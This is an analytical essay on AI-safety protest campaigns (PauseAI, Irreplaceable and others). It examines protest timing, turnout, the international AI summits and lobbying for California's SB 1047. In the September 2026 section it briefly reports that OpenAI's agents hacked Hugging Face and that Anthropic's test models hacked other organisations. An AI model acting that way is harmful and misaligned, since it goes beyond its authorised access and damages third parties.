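The aims shifted between the two San Francisco marches. Two days before the first, Trazzi (2026) wrote in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* that about 140 people would ask the chief executives to "make statements on whether they would stop" if every other major lab credibly did the same. In July, he expected about 200 people from 13 groups to ask the chief executives to commit to stopping, and this time he explicitly included China in the condition.

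Trazzi explained that a chief executive who "expects" to pause has not committed to anything. He was presumably referring to the Anthropic Institute's statement that, if verification existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" alongside other developers. The change was mostly in emphasis, because the March call had already used the word "commit". But it made the demand harder to meet, partly because the companies had moved towards the easier version. Adding China also made the condition less likely to be met, and American chief executives can do little about that.

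In September Trazzi also changed the target. Amodei and Altman had advocated government intervention to pace AI development the previous week, and Trazzi complained that the federal government had not yet responded. On 15 September he called the march to City Hall for 9 a.m. on Thursday 17 September. It would start at OpenAI and pass Anthropic, and he invited the companies' employees to join, but this time the protesters would make no demands of the chief executives.

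## The case for letting events and numbers set the date

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK has a plan for mass protest in Britain that does not depend on the official calendar. He expects the chapter's protests to keep growing as AI improves and more people worry, then to grow very suddenly when something goes wrong. On this view, the best time to protest is when many people are already worried, ideally just after a trigger event, meaning an accident, a public warning or another unscheduled event that suddenly raises concern.

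### A bell curve of concern

Miller imagines that each person needs a certain amount of evidence before becoming concerned about superhuman AI, and that these thresholds form a bell curve across the population. As AI improves, people see more evidence, and a larger share pass their threshold. He therefore relies mostly on other organisations and on AI progress to raise concern, and calls AI progress one of PauseAI UK's most effective marketing tools. He sees the group's job as turning whatever concern exists at a given time into the biggest protest possible.

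If the bell curve is a normal distribution, the share of people who are concerned is Φ((e − μ)/σ), where e is the evidence people have seen, μ is the average threshold, σ is the standard deviation of thresholds and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When e is four standard deviations below μ, about 3 people in 100,000 are concerned, and an accident that raises e by half a standard deviation adds about 20 more. When e is only one standard deviation below μ, the same accident raises the share from 16% to 31%. A movement that has waited for concern to spread can therefore gain far more people from one event.

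The same formula gives reason to doubt that the number of concerned people will keep doubling at a steady rate. In the example, the early accident multiplies that number by seven, while the later one only doubles it. Growth slows as concern approaches the middle of the curve, unless evidence arrives faster and faster. Miller expects evidence to speed up in this way because he thinks AI capabilities are improving exponentially.

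It is also unclear whether the curve measures concern or willingness to march. If four fifths of people already tell pollsters they are concerned, as the PauseAI Australia volunteer had read, most people have passed the threshold for concern but almost none have passed the one for marching. Even if better AI doesn't get them to march, a friend who is going might.

### Doubling every seven months

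According to Miller, attendance at PauseAI UK's protests has doubled about every seven months since the chapter began, though he calls the growth only "(very) roughly" exponential. His caution is justified, because the London protests before the Seoul and Paris summits, nine months apart, each drew about 20 people. A year after the Paris protest, 300 people marched through King's Cross, but about half came from Pull the Plug, so the coalition accounts for much of the increase.

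If turnout doubled every seven months, 300 people in February 2026 would become about 730 by November. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that PauseAI's London march on 21 November drew around 1,000, although Anadolu reported only hundreds at a London march that month. Both figures roughly fit the trend, but a few crowd estimates can't distinguish doubling every seven months from doubling every five or ten.

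Miller wants a million people to march in Westminster. Reaching that from 300 means nearly twelve more doublings, which at his rate would take until about the end of 2032. He thinks the danger could arrive sooner, so he needs an event to speed up the growth.

In the meantime, PauseAI UK sets its own dates by scheduling protests around conferences. Miller finds it much easier to get people to sign up for a conference or talk, and organisers can then ask them to register for a protest around the same time. In June 2025, around 60 volunteers came to London for PauseAI's first conference, the same month as its protest outside Google DeepMind. In his review of the chapter's year, Miller planned another London event within six months, with a protest at least twice as large as the February march.

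### What Miller would do after an accident

Miller describes two ways PauseAI UK might bring about a pause, both involving an AI accident. In one, the chapter has become a lobby of 10,000 dedicated volunteers, modelled on the American sugar industry, whose supporters once kept a politician's phone ringing for five weeks. After an accident, the volunteers would contact every major British newspaper to make sure reports mentioned a global pause. They would also protest every day outside Downing Street, and at any event the prime minister attended, until he or she opened negotiations.

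In the other story, protests keep doubling until a serious but survivable catastrophe makes millions of people fear for their lives. PauseAI UK immediately announces a march, volunteers spread the sign-up page, a million people come, and the prime minister has to respond. Neither story depends on a summit or a scheduled vote. A crowd of that size would force the government to make a decision it had not planned.

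### September 2026

Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 partly tested this approach. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More details emerged throughout August, and over 50 public interest organisations urged Congress to investigate, according to Tech Policy Press' *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). By 10 August, Anthropic had also announced that its test models had hacked other organisations. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) noted this when it asked the Speaker of the House to schedule hearings. PauseAI's *Into the endgame* (2026) predicted that if anyone was left to look back, they would remember that summer as "the moment when everything changed".

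But support for PauseAI UK surged only in September, after warnings from people inside the companies. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a call to protest from a new American campaign group, lists several of these warnings with their dates. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee who had resigned from Anthropic, said that neither company was acting responsibly. The same day Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. An OpenAI researcher issued a warning on the 10th, as did the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI on the 12th and 14th. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that by the 12th British parliamentarians were also pressing Andy Burnham to act.

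PauseAI UK protested at the gates of Downing Street about a week after Coxon and Hubinger spoke. Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) dates the protest to Tuesday 15 September, while IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates it to the following day. According to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, a volunteer named Laiba Rehman had helped to organise an "emergency protest" in response to Coxon's resignation, presumably this one.

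Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days. Miller told him that only two people came to the chapter's first protest, outside Google DeepMind in 2023, and that the chapter had grown fairly steadily for three years until "suddenly last week it has all completely changed".

This is good evidence that events can recruit people much faster than steady growth does, but it fits less well with the kind of event Miller had planned for. The hacks had been public for weeks before the surge, and Miller credits Coxon with making people understand the message. Perhaps the warnings alone were enough, or perhaps people believed them only because they had already read about the hacks. If warnings are enough, campaigners may not have to wait for a disaster, but they do have to wait for people inside the companies to speak. Some sceptics instead said the announcements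 were a marketing ploy.

It is also much easier to sign up as a supporter than to attend a protest. Foot gives no figure for the crowd at Downing Street. If "tens of thousands" of new supporters means at least 20,000, then at most about 5% of them joined the November march of about 1,000 people, even if all the marchers were new supporters.

On the Tuesday of that week Louise Haigh, Burnham's deputy, told a trade union conference in Brighton that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of developing AI and was ready to work with international partners. She referred to the developers rather than the protesters, so she might well have said the same if nobody had gone to Downing Street.

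### The walkout of 20 October

Irreplaceable, the group that collected the September warnings, called a National Walkout to Freeze AI for Tuesday 20 October. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national trade unions had founded the group, which launched in August to win federal legislation. By the week of the walkout, it listed 22 partners, including the Women's March, National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race.

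Activists joined the walkout in 50 American cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). They wanted a pause in AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules, but in San Francisco they gathered outside OpenAI. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported two days beforehand that the Boston organisers had chosen the Massachusetts State House. State legislators can't pass a national freeze either. The walkout therefore counts as a legislative protest because of its demand, a company-office protest because of one of its locations, and a multi-city protest because it took place in many cities.

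Turnout seems to have been modest. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office, KQED reports. Dozens of students walked out at SUNY Purchase, a state college north of New York City, and others did at Fordham University, according to News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). No national count appears to have been published. If the 50 sites drew between 25 and 100 people each, the total was between 1,250 and 5,000.

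Students were willing to walk out in much larger numbers that month. On 8 October, students at more than 200 campuses walked out against sexual violence after an alleged gang rape at Cornell University drew national attention, and hundreds joined at UCLA alone, according to the Daily Bruin's *Hundreds of UCLA students participate in national walkout against sexual violence* (2026). Both walkouts responded to a trigger event, so that alone does not explain why the AI walkout reached only a quarter as many places. By the AI walkout, six weeks had passed since the first of the September warnings, and Irreplaceable was two months old. A few days beforehand, Irreplaceable still listed "Details coming soon" for 22 sites, 19 of them campuses.

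The coalition's reasons for choosing 20 October are less clear than its reasons for protesting. Irreplaceable's call relies on the September warnings and on the nuclear freeze campaign, which brought a million people to Central Park in New York on 12 June 1982. The organisers of that rally timed it to a United Nations special session on disarmament, so it is at least as good a precedent for summit protests as for the October walkout. *Our Plan*, Irreplaceable's longer timetable, does not include an October walkout, which suggests that the organisers added it in response to the September warnings.

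The date did have some advantages. A student walkout needs a weekday in term time, and the midterm elections were two weeks away, so candidates had a reason to listen to voters. But according to Resistbot's petition *America needs representation, not neglect of difficult issues before November*, the House of Representatives had gone into recess until after the election. It could not have voted on a freeze that day, so protesters could get at most a promise from a member.

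### The August recess

Some of the same groups had already tried protesting while Congress was away. On 10 August more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has its lobbying office, blocks from the White House. Police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry after two hours, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*. The climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI group QuitGPT organised the protest.

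The sit-in was one of a series of protests held in more than 20 states during the recess to demand that elected officials "Dump Big Tech", according to Common Dreams (2026). A recess is a sensible time to approach members of Congress because they are home in their districts, where constituents can visit them. For example, dozens of people rallied outside Representative Rob Bresnahan's office in Hazleton, Pennsylvania, and others marched against Representative Tom Kean Jr. in New Jersey. The students in Washington were protesting in the city that members had just left, but their target was a company, so they did not need Congress to be there.

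*Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*, an In These Times article by two participants, reports more than a thousand people at more than 40 protests. More than 300 were outside the New York office of Palantir, a data company, and over 100 protested against a data centre in Ypsilanti, Michigan, so the other protests averaged perhaps 15 or 20 people each. Many were protesting about electricity, water, deportations or campaign donations rather than frontier AI.

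The August protests are still a useful comparison because they took place before the September warnings. If a trigger event greatly increases the number of people willing to protest, the October walkout should have been much larger than they were. It reached slightly more places, but the crowd outside OpenAI in San Francisco was no bigger than the one that had occupied the company's lobby in Washington. The comparison is rough, since the cities and organisers differed and students risking arrest are unusually committed, but it suggests that the September surge did not quickly lead to larger street protests in the United States.

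### Unplanned events and fading concern

An organisation can't book a venue, brief journalists or train stewards for an event without knowing its date. If it waits for such an event, it also has to survive until the event happens. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, and when Miller wrote his review it had money only until the end of June 2026. If that money had run out, there might have been nobody to organise the September protest at Downing Street.

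Waiting for an accident is particularly awkward for people who expect accidents to get worse. Miller's plan needs a catastrophe serious enough to frighten millions of people but mild enough to leave time for a treaty. *Into the endgame* predicted that humanity would probably lose control of AI, or see a large-scale catastrophe, with the next generation of systems. If so, there may be few useful warnings left.

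Concern may also fade before a legislature votes. On 17 September, nine days after Hubinger's warning, 107 Democrats in the House urged its Speaker, Mike Johnson, to call off the recess so that members could vote on safeguards for AI (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). The House still stayed away until after the election on 3 November. Anyone who became worried in early September would have had to stay worried for about two months before the House could act.

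There is some evidence that people did. London's November march was probably the largest PauseAI had held there, and hundreds more people marched on 5 December with Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, according to Mills. Turnout in San Francisco was less encouraging. About 150 people came to the Stop the AI Race protest on 14 November, roughly the number Michaël Trazzi had expected at the first march in March. If the September surge had lasted there, the crowd should have been considerably larger.

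### Building first

The reply is that campaigners should build the organisation first and then use whichever moment arrives. They can't choose when a researcher resigns, but they can have a mailing list, trained volunteers and a press contact ready. Miller's local groups are meant to give talks, lobby their MPs, advertise protests and arrange transport to them. This preparation probably helps explain why PauseAI UK could protest within about a week in September, while Irreplaceable's walkout took six weeks to organise.

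But it did not produce anything like the march Miller describes. His plan is to announce a mass protest as soon as the public becomes alarmed, but PauseAI UK's big march came almost ten weeks after the protest at Downing Street. An organisation that could bring out 300 people in February, with help from another group, was probably too small to make full use of September. That is an argument for building the organisation faster, and perhaps for holding regular protests at summits and company offices to give volunteers practice.

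Building first does not remove the need for a calendar either. On the day of the midterms, McCoy (2026) urged organisers in *The Fight Against Big Tech's AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms* to carry on after the election, and pointed to labour struggles and grassroots coalitions as models. Irreplaceable's timetable starts with recruitment in 2026 and a coalition in 2027, but its later steps follow the political calendar. In 2028, Irreplaceable wants every politician seeking its supporters' votes to endorse a slowdown. In 2029, it plans to press a new president and Congress to pass a federal law within their first hundred days. Someone who joined because of Coxon's warning would have to stay involved for more than two years to be there for that vote.

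## Did the protests change what the summits did?

PauseAI hints that it helped bring about the first AI summit. Its main goal in 2023 was to convince one government to host a summit, and it later pointed out that Britain announced one "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest". The dates are worth checking because, if the protest caused the announcement, it had a far larger effect on a summit than any AI safety protest since.

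### How Britain came to host a summit

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter calling for a six-month pause |
| 19–22 May | PauseAI protests outside Google DeepMind in London |
| 20 and 23 May | PauseAI protests outside OpenAI in San Francisco and Microsoft in Brussels |
| 24 May | Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
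| 30 May | Hundreds of AI scientists publish a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
| 7 June | The British government announces the summit |
| 8 June | PauseAI protests in Parliament Square |

PauseAI's list of past protests starts on 19 May, nineteen days before the announcement, so "5 weeks" seems to be a mistake. The shorter gap makes the coincidence more striking, but also makes it less likely that the protest influenced the summit. Sunak was visiting Washington when his government announced the summit, and his officials had presumably been consulting the Americans for at least part of those nineteen days.

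PauseAI did ask for a summit before Britain announced one. It described its May protest at Google DeepMind as one "to demand a summit to pause AI development". But it is doubtful that anyone in government noticed. The protest was outside a company rather than a government building, and Jones reports that Joseph Miller and Alistair Stewart, who started the British chapter, set up a table with a banner and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies. PauseAI did not take its demand to Parliament Square until 8 June, the day after the government announced the summit.

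The government had plenty of other reasons to act. A week after the summit, Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak there, explained the timing to MPs in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said Sunak had seen the summer of 2023 as the calm before the storm. He also said that OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, and that he expected the models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times that investment. Nobody could say in advance what those models would be able to do.

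Clifford's account does not rule out that public pressure mattered, because an official looking back on a decision will probably prefer an explanation like this to one about pressure. But worries about AI had already reached the government by other routes. Clifford had told an interviewer that even the short-term risks were "pretty scary", according to the IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*, although he later said the more alarming headlines did not reflect his views.

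If a campaign outside government deserves credit for the summit, the open letter is a much better candidate than the protests. More than 33,000 people signed it, and it came out two months before PauseAI's first protest. Its organiser, Anthony Aguirre, also saw the summit as a continuation of his cause. He told Axios he was "pretty hopeful" that the British process was now the best bet for slowing AI down, which Axios noted was a subtle change from asking for a six-month pause (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023).

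### Bletchley Park, November 2023

PauseAI organised two protests for the summit itself. The first took place in several cities on Saturday 21 October. *Tomorrow the largest AI Safety protest ever*, a call to join it, lists seven locations in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. The press release from PauseAI (2023) announced protests in eight countries, including Israel and Germany, but the list of events on the same page has no entry for Jerusalem or Berlin, so the lower figure is safer.

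The best turnout figure is for San Francisco, where an attendee estimated a crowd of 30 to 40 people and knew about 80% of them personally. He was commenting on *TOMORROW*, the same call on another forum. He guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 passers-by had noticed the protest, but he did not know whether it had achieved anything. An organiser said in the same discussion that the protest was aimed mainly at the governments attending the British summit. The passers-by could have told their own representatives about it, but they were far from anyone drafting a declaration.

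*New Pause AI demand for moratorium* (Foot, 2023) reports that the London protesters planned to meet in Parliament Square and call for a global moratorium. Stewart told Foot that the government seemed to be taking the issue seriously compared with other administrations, and that the protesters' job was to say that "we are not doing enough". The government pointed to the AI Standards Hub, which it had set up to work on technical standards, and a minister praised Britain's leadership, but the reply did not address a moratorium.

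Other campaigners were trying to reach the same delegates. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) describes a small set of billboards in London asking for a pause, and a larger campaign by a group called Control AI, which had commissioned a poll showing that 60% of Britons supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. It would be hard to tell which campaign had caused any increase in concern among delegates arriving at Bletchley Park.

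The second protest was at the venue on 1 November, the opening day. A small group gathered at 6 a.m. with signs such as "Just don't build AGI", according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most tasks.) Few delegates are likely to have read the signs. Rowley (2023), in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, describes high metal fences, road blocks and police on bikes, horses and foot, and could not get close enough to see the park's grass. Sunak warned that it was "important not to be alarmist".

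PauseAI had asked for three things:

- Policymakers should restrict the most dangerous models before companies start training them.
- Companies should say publicly that they would support a pause in principle.
- The people invited to the summit should put safety ahead of economic growth.

It got something close to the third, because the government had already called the meeting to discuss safety. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said in September that the event was "aimed specifically at frontier AI". The declaration said there was potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. But The Oxford Scientist noted that a moratorium was conspicuously missing from the discussions, and Stewart called the result insufficient.

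The agreement on testing came closest to restricting companies. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that nine leading developers had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. PauseAI wanted restrictions to apply before training, because it is very hard to stop a capability from spreading once it exists, but under the agreement a company could train any model and have governments test it afterwards.

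The agreement also left out China. China signed the declaration and joined the ministers' discussions, but the organisers had always planned a separate session on testing for "like-minded" countries. Clifford said that Chinese AI companies had no customers in the West and western ones had none in China, so the two sides did not need a common testing regime. A pause would need such a regime, or something similar, so that each side could check on the other.

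As Clifford had predicted, the summit produced no "hard controls", but it went better than the organisers had expected. He told MPs that in the summer they would probably have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda. They also got the declaration, the testing agreement, two further summits and a scientific report on frontier AI, chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. PauseAI's October and November protests came too late to explain much of this, though the group could claim some credit because it was protesting during the months when expectations rose. Clifford credits the British government with persuading Bengio and getting China to take part.

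### Seoul, May 2024

On Monday 13 May 2024, eight days before the Seoul summit, PauseAI held protests in thirteen countries. In London, Gordon reports, about 20 people stood outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and chanted "stop the race, it's not safe". The location was sensible because Britain was co-hosting the summit and the department was expected to house the small team supporting Bengio's report. Officials were also likely to be inside, since it was a working day.

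PauseAI probably did not protest in South Korea. Gordon names six of the thirteen countries: the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. None is in Asia, where PauseAI still had no organised presence two years later.

PauseAI (2024) repeated its three requests from the previous autumn almost word for word. On the day, protesters also called for a freeze on new frontier models until companies allowed thorough safety evaluations.

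The summits came closest to giving PauseAI what it wanted on the second half of that demand. At Seoul, companies promised to test their models for severe risks and to publish, before the Paris summit, safety frameworks explaining how they would handle those risks. They did not agree to a freeze, and no government could punish them for breaking these promises, as Google's later conduct over Gemini 2.5 Pro showed.

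The simplest explanation for the Seoul commitments is that they continued the work of the previous summit at Bletchley Park, where companies had already agreed to let governments test their models. The first version of Bengio's report also came out as the Seoul summit opened, according to CSIS. The summit organisers would have had to negotiate the wording of the commitments with each company, and they are unlikely to have left this until the last eight days.

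There were also signs that governments were losing interest. Fast Company Middle East described a lower-key event without the star guests of Bletchley Park, and reported that Canada and the Netherlands had said they would not send representatives. PauseAI supporters had called protests in both countries the previous October, but seven months later it was not obvious that the protests had made either government keener on AI summits.

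### Paris, February 2025

For the Paris summit, PauseAI announced protests in eighteen cities in sixteen countries, scheduled for 7 to 11 February 2025. How many went ahead is much harder to establish. PauseAI later described the event as larger than the one before Seoul, with Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the new countries. The original list included Kinshasa but no Kenyan city, so either Kenya joined late or PauseAI made a mistake.

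| City | What organisers planned | Known turnout |
|---|---|---|
| London | A protest in Parliament Square on Sunday 9 February | About 20 |
| Melbourne | A protest outside the State Library on Saturday 8 February | 12 or 13 registered |
| New York | Protests on three days, Sunday to Tuesday | None published |
| Berlin | A protest at Invalidenstraße 44, the address of the ministry for digital affairs | None published |
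| Copenhagen | A protest with printed signs, then dinner | None published |
| Victoria, Canada | An information session, a group photograph and a vigil | None published |

The Melbourne figure counts registrations, not attendance. *'Most Dangerous Technology Ever'* (Swan, 2025) reports that organisers had a dozen registrations the day before and hoped for more. PauseAI Australia's *AI Safety Protest, Melbourne, Australia (by PauseAI)* now shows 13. If all eighteen cities drew about as many people as London, about 360 people took part worldwide. The real total was probably lower, since London has one of PauseAI's strongest chapters.

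Some of the events were hardly protests. *International Paris AI Summit Protest (Victoria, Canada)* invited people to eat pizza, make signs and pose for a photograph, then join a silent vigil that was also open to anyone afraid of war, pandemics or asteroids. The event may have helped worried people meet each other, but the Canadian delegation is unlikely to have heard about it. In Paris, the French branch, Pause IA, planned a conference for the weekend before the summit. Its *Presentation Document* proposed a full day of talks on AI governance for experts, organisations and the public, which was perhaps a better format when so many specialists were visiting the city.

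PauseAI wanted delegates to focus on safety, work towards treaties and plan international bodies to enforce them. It had also collected signatures for a petition asking for this and future summits to focus on safety. On 4 February, Vinje (2025) thanked the signatories in *Thanks for supporting our petition that AI-safety should be the focus* and invited those who were still concerned to join the protests. A complete draft of the statement had existed for five days by then.

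The New York organisers seem to have misunderstood what would happen in Paris. They wanted the "few influential individuals" there to "vote to enforce AI safety at an international level", according to PauseAI NYC's *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)*. But no such vote was planned. Delegates could choose whether to sign a nonbinding statement.

The Paris summit moved in the opposite direction from what PauseAI wanted. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, an article from the British security think tank RUSI, calls the summit a setback for managing the risks of AI. The programme had no session for companies to report on the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul. France wanted to attract money for its AI industry. It invited more than 1,000 people, compared with about 100 at Bletchley Park, and announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion, CSIS reports.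 The larger guest list suited France's aim but made agreement much harder.

Protesters could still have influenced whether their own governments signed, and London and Melbourne make a useful comparison. Miller told Jones that he wanted the British government to show international leadership on AI safety. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, did not attend, and Britain refused to sign. Its stated reasons, which slightly resembled PauseAI's complaint, were that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not cover national security enough. But Britain was more likely staying close to Washington than responding to the 20 protesters in Parliament Square. The United States also refused to sign, after Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety.

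The Melbourne protesters wanted Australia to argue for making safety a priority. Ed Husic, the minister responsible, sent senior officials to Paris instead of going himself, and Australia signed the statement. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the text as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. After protests of about the same size with much the same message, one government refused to sign and the other signed, but neither decision gave the protesters what they had asked for.

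### New Delhi, February 2026

PauseAI changed its approach for the New Delhi summit. On its page about the summit, PauseAI asks supporters to sign a petition and email their country's policymakers, and says each takes about a minute. The page does not mention a street protest. The London march that Transformer covered took place just after the summit ended and targeted AI companies.

When the page was written, the email tool covered thirteen countries, ten of them European, and Germany was to be added later. It had no option for India, which was setting the summit's agenda, or for the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. PauseAI probably had too few supporters in India to do much about this, and PauseAI US runs its own campaigns. But without those countries, the campaign mainly pressured governments with little control over the summit or the technology.

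PauseAI had promised to publish the results. Da Rui and Fournes mention thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries but don't say how many people sent them. This matters because one supporter can email a dozen politicians, and politicians care about the number of voters rather than messages.

The campaign asked for mandatory evaluations, oversight with real powers and binding commitments, not a pause. A nonbinding declaration could not provide any of these. PauseAI had warned that safety might disappear from the agenda.

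The emails may have done some good in the capitals where they arrived. An official in Prague or Bucharest who had never heard from a constituent about AI may have heard from fifty. But that would have affected Czech or Romanian politics, and the effect would show up later, if at all, in what those governments said at home or proposed at the next summit.

### More protests and less safety

PauseAI's summit campaigns generally spread as safety lost its place on the agenda. The hosts even dropped the word from the title.

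| Official name | Countries with protests or campaigns | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, 2023 | 6 | The purpose of the meeting |
| AI Seoul Summit, 2024 | 13 | One of the main subjects, with promises from companies |
| AI Action Summit, 2025 | 16 announced | A minor subject |
| AI Impact Summit, 2026 | 14, by email | No binding commitments |

The protests probably did not backfire, partly because summits that focus less on safety give campaigners more to protest about. PauseAI called its Paris protests because the summit's organisers had left so little time for safety, and it warned supporters about New Delhi for the same reason.

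The hosts' own interests explain the decline much better. Sunak wanted to lead the world on AI safety, whereas France wanted investment and a broader agenda. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, so the US, home to the most advanced AI companies, no longer wanted to discuss restrictions on them. The number of protesters in Parliament Square had little to do with any of this.

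The record does not prove that summit protests are useless either. If a campaign on this scale had a 1% chance of changing what a summit agrees, the chance of four failures in a row would be 0.99⁴, or about 96%. If such campaigns never worked, it would be 100%, so four failures can hardly distinguish a small chance of success from none. They do count against more optimistic views, because campaigns with an even chance of success would fail four times in a row only about 6% of the time.

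The protests might be worth holding even if they had only a 1% chance of success. The San Francisco organiser put the cost of an October 2023 protest at around $2,000, not counting her salary. An attendee replied that it was realistically more than $10,000, counting the time of everyone who came. Even the higher figure is tiny compared with the value of a treaty that prevented a catastrophe. But this argument works only if the chance is really 1%, and it would also justify many other cheap things that volunteers could do in a day.

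The four results also provide very little evidence about large protests. PauseAI has never brought a large crowd to one of these summits, so nobody knows how a government would respond to that.

### What would show an effect

The best evidence that the protests had an effect would be a change in a draft. Negotiators barely changed the Paris text after 30 January, eight days before the protests began. This nearly rules out an effect on the wording, but it doesn't show whether earlier emails or petitions affected the first draft.

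For the other summits, researchers would need drafts from before and after each protest, and each government's comments on them. If British negotiators had asked for stronger language on loss of control in the week after a protest outside their ministry, that would be some evidence that the protest influenced them. The evidence would be stronger if they had not asked for it before and no scientist or company had suggested it.

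Accounts from officials can also help, but a minister who opposes a pause has a reason to deny the protesters' influence, and a sympathetic one has a reason to overstate it. Private notes from the time are more reliable than speeches or memoirs. A ministerial briefing that mentioned the protest outside and recommended a different line on safety would be strong evidence of influence, unlike a polite remark to a campaigner at a conference.

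The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* records a discussion that French MPs held after the Paris summit with Anne Bouverot, who organised the summit as President Macron's special envoy. Google France's head of institutional relations and an adviser from the foreign ministry also spoke. MPs could have asked Bouverot directly whether protests had any bearing on the summit's agenda.

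Campaigners can make an effect easier to detect by asking one government for one thing it would not otherwise do. PauseAI's German branch came close to doing this on 1 November 2026, when about 90 people gathered at the Brandenburg Gate the day before the federal government's Digital Summit. They wanted Germany to start negotiating an international AI agreement with other EU members and partners such as Britain, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026). If Germany proposes such talks before the Geneva summit, the protesters will have a better claim to influence than any earlier protesters, though 153 professors who backed an appeal for an agreement could also claim some credit.

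## Did protests change votes on AI laws?

Legislators vote in public and usually on a known date, so a protest's effect should be easier to trace on a bill than on a summit text. But supporters of AI safety laws seem to have rarely held street protests for them. They have relied on phone calls, letters and meetings. The best-documented demonstrations outside legislatures, in Brussels and Washington in 2026, did not coincide with a vote.

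### SB 1047 in California

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill would have required companies to run safety tests on any model that cost more than $100 million to train, and to limit the risks they found, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reports that it would also have made developers liable for catastrophic harms.

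| Date in 2024 | Decision | What supporters did beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | The Senate passes the bill 32–1 | Emails and calls to legislators during the hearings |
| 15 August | The Assembly's appropriations committee hears the bill, and Wiener amends it | Emails and calls to the committee's chair and vice-chair |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes the amended bill 48–16, and the Senate then agrees 30–9 | Hundreds of emails and dozens of calls to Assembly members |
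| 29 September | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes the bill | Thousands of calls, a petition, open letters and an aeroplane banner |

The vote counts come from Bustamante's *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (2024). The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the last two as 49–15 and 29–9, but a difference of one vote doesn't matter here.

Before the committee hearing, a call to action titled *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047* asked people to email and phone the chair, Buffy Wicks, and the vice-chair, Kate Sanchez, and urge them to advance the bill without weakening it. The bill advanced, but Wiener amended it substantially on industry advice, dropping a new state division for frontier models and a penalty for perjury. Brice reports that Anthropic was heavily involved in the final version, which made clear that the state would not punish a company unless its model harmed the public.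 A one-minute phone call from a constituent could at best help the bill advance, while companies that sent detailed comments could change its text.

The calls before the Assembly vote probably did not decide it. The bill needed 41 votes and got 48, so the campaign changed the outcome only if it won over at least eight members. The advocacy group Accountable Tech says it contributed hundreds of emails and dozens of calls, in its *Statement on Gov. Newsom's Veto of California's Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024). That is roughly one call and a few emails for each of the 80 members. Other groups also organised calls, but probably not enough to win over eight members.

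Supporters then had a month to persuade Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. The SB 1047 coalition asked them to post on Twitter, phone the governor's office, sign a petition, send a message through his website and write him a letter, and to mention which town they lived in. On 3 September, five organisations urged him to sign in an open letter, Center for AI Policy's *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047* (2024). On 9 September, a plane circled the Capitol in Sacramento for three hours, towing a banner with a message to sign the bill that day, according to Economic Security California Action's *SB 1047 Takes Flight!* (2024). More than a hundred Hollywood figures also backed the bill. The sponsors counted over 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September, and Accountable Tech collected more than 7,300 signatures, though people outside California could also sign.

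No notable street demonstration seems to have taken place at any stage. The plane was the nearest thing to a public demonstration. Wiener held his press conference with women's groups, young people and doctors online, according to the National Organization for Women's *In Dreamforce 'stunt,' Newsom signs AI bills to rein in election misinformation*. PauseAI US ran email and letter-writing workshops for the bill but protested only at company offices and international meetings.

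### The governor's stated reasons

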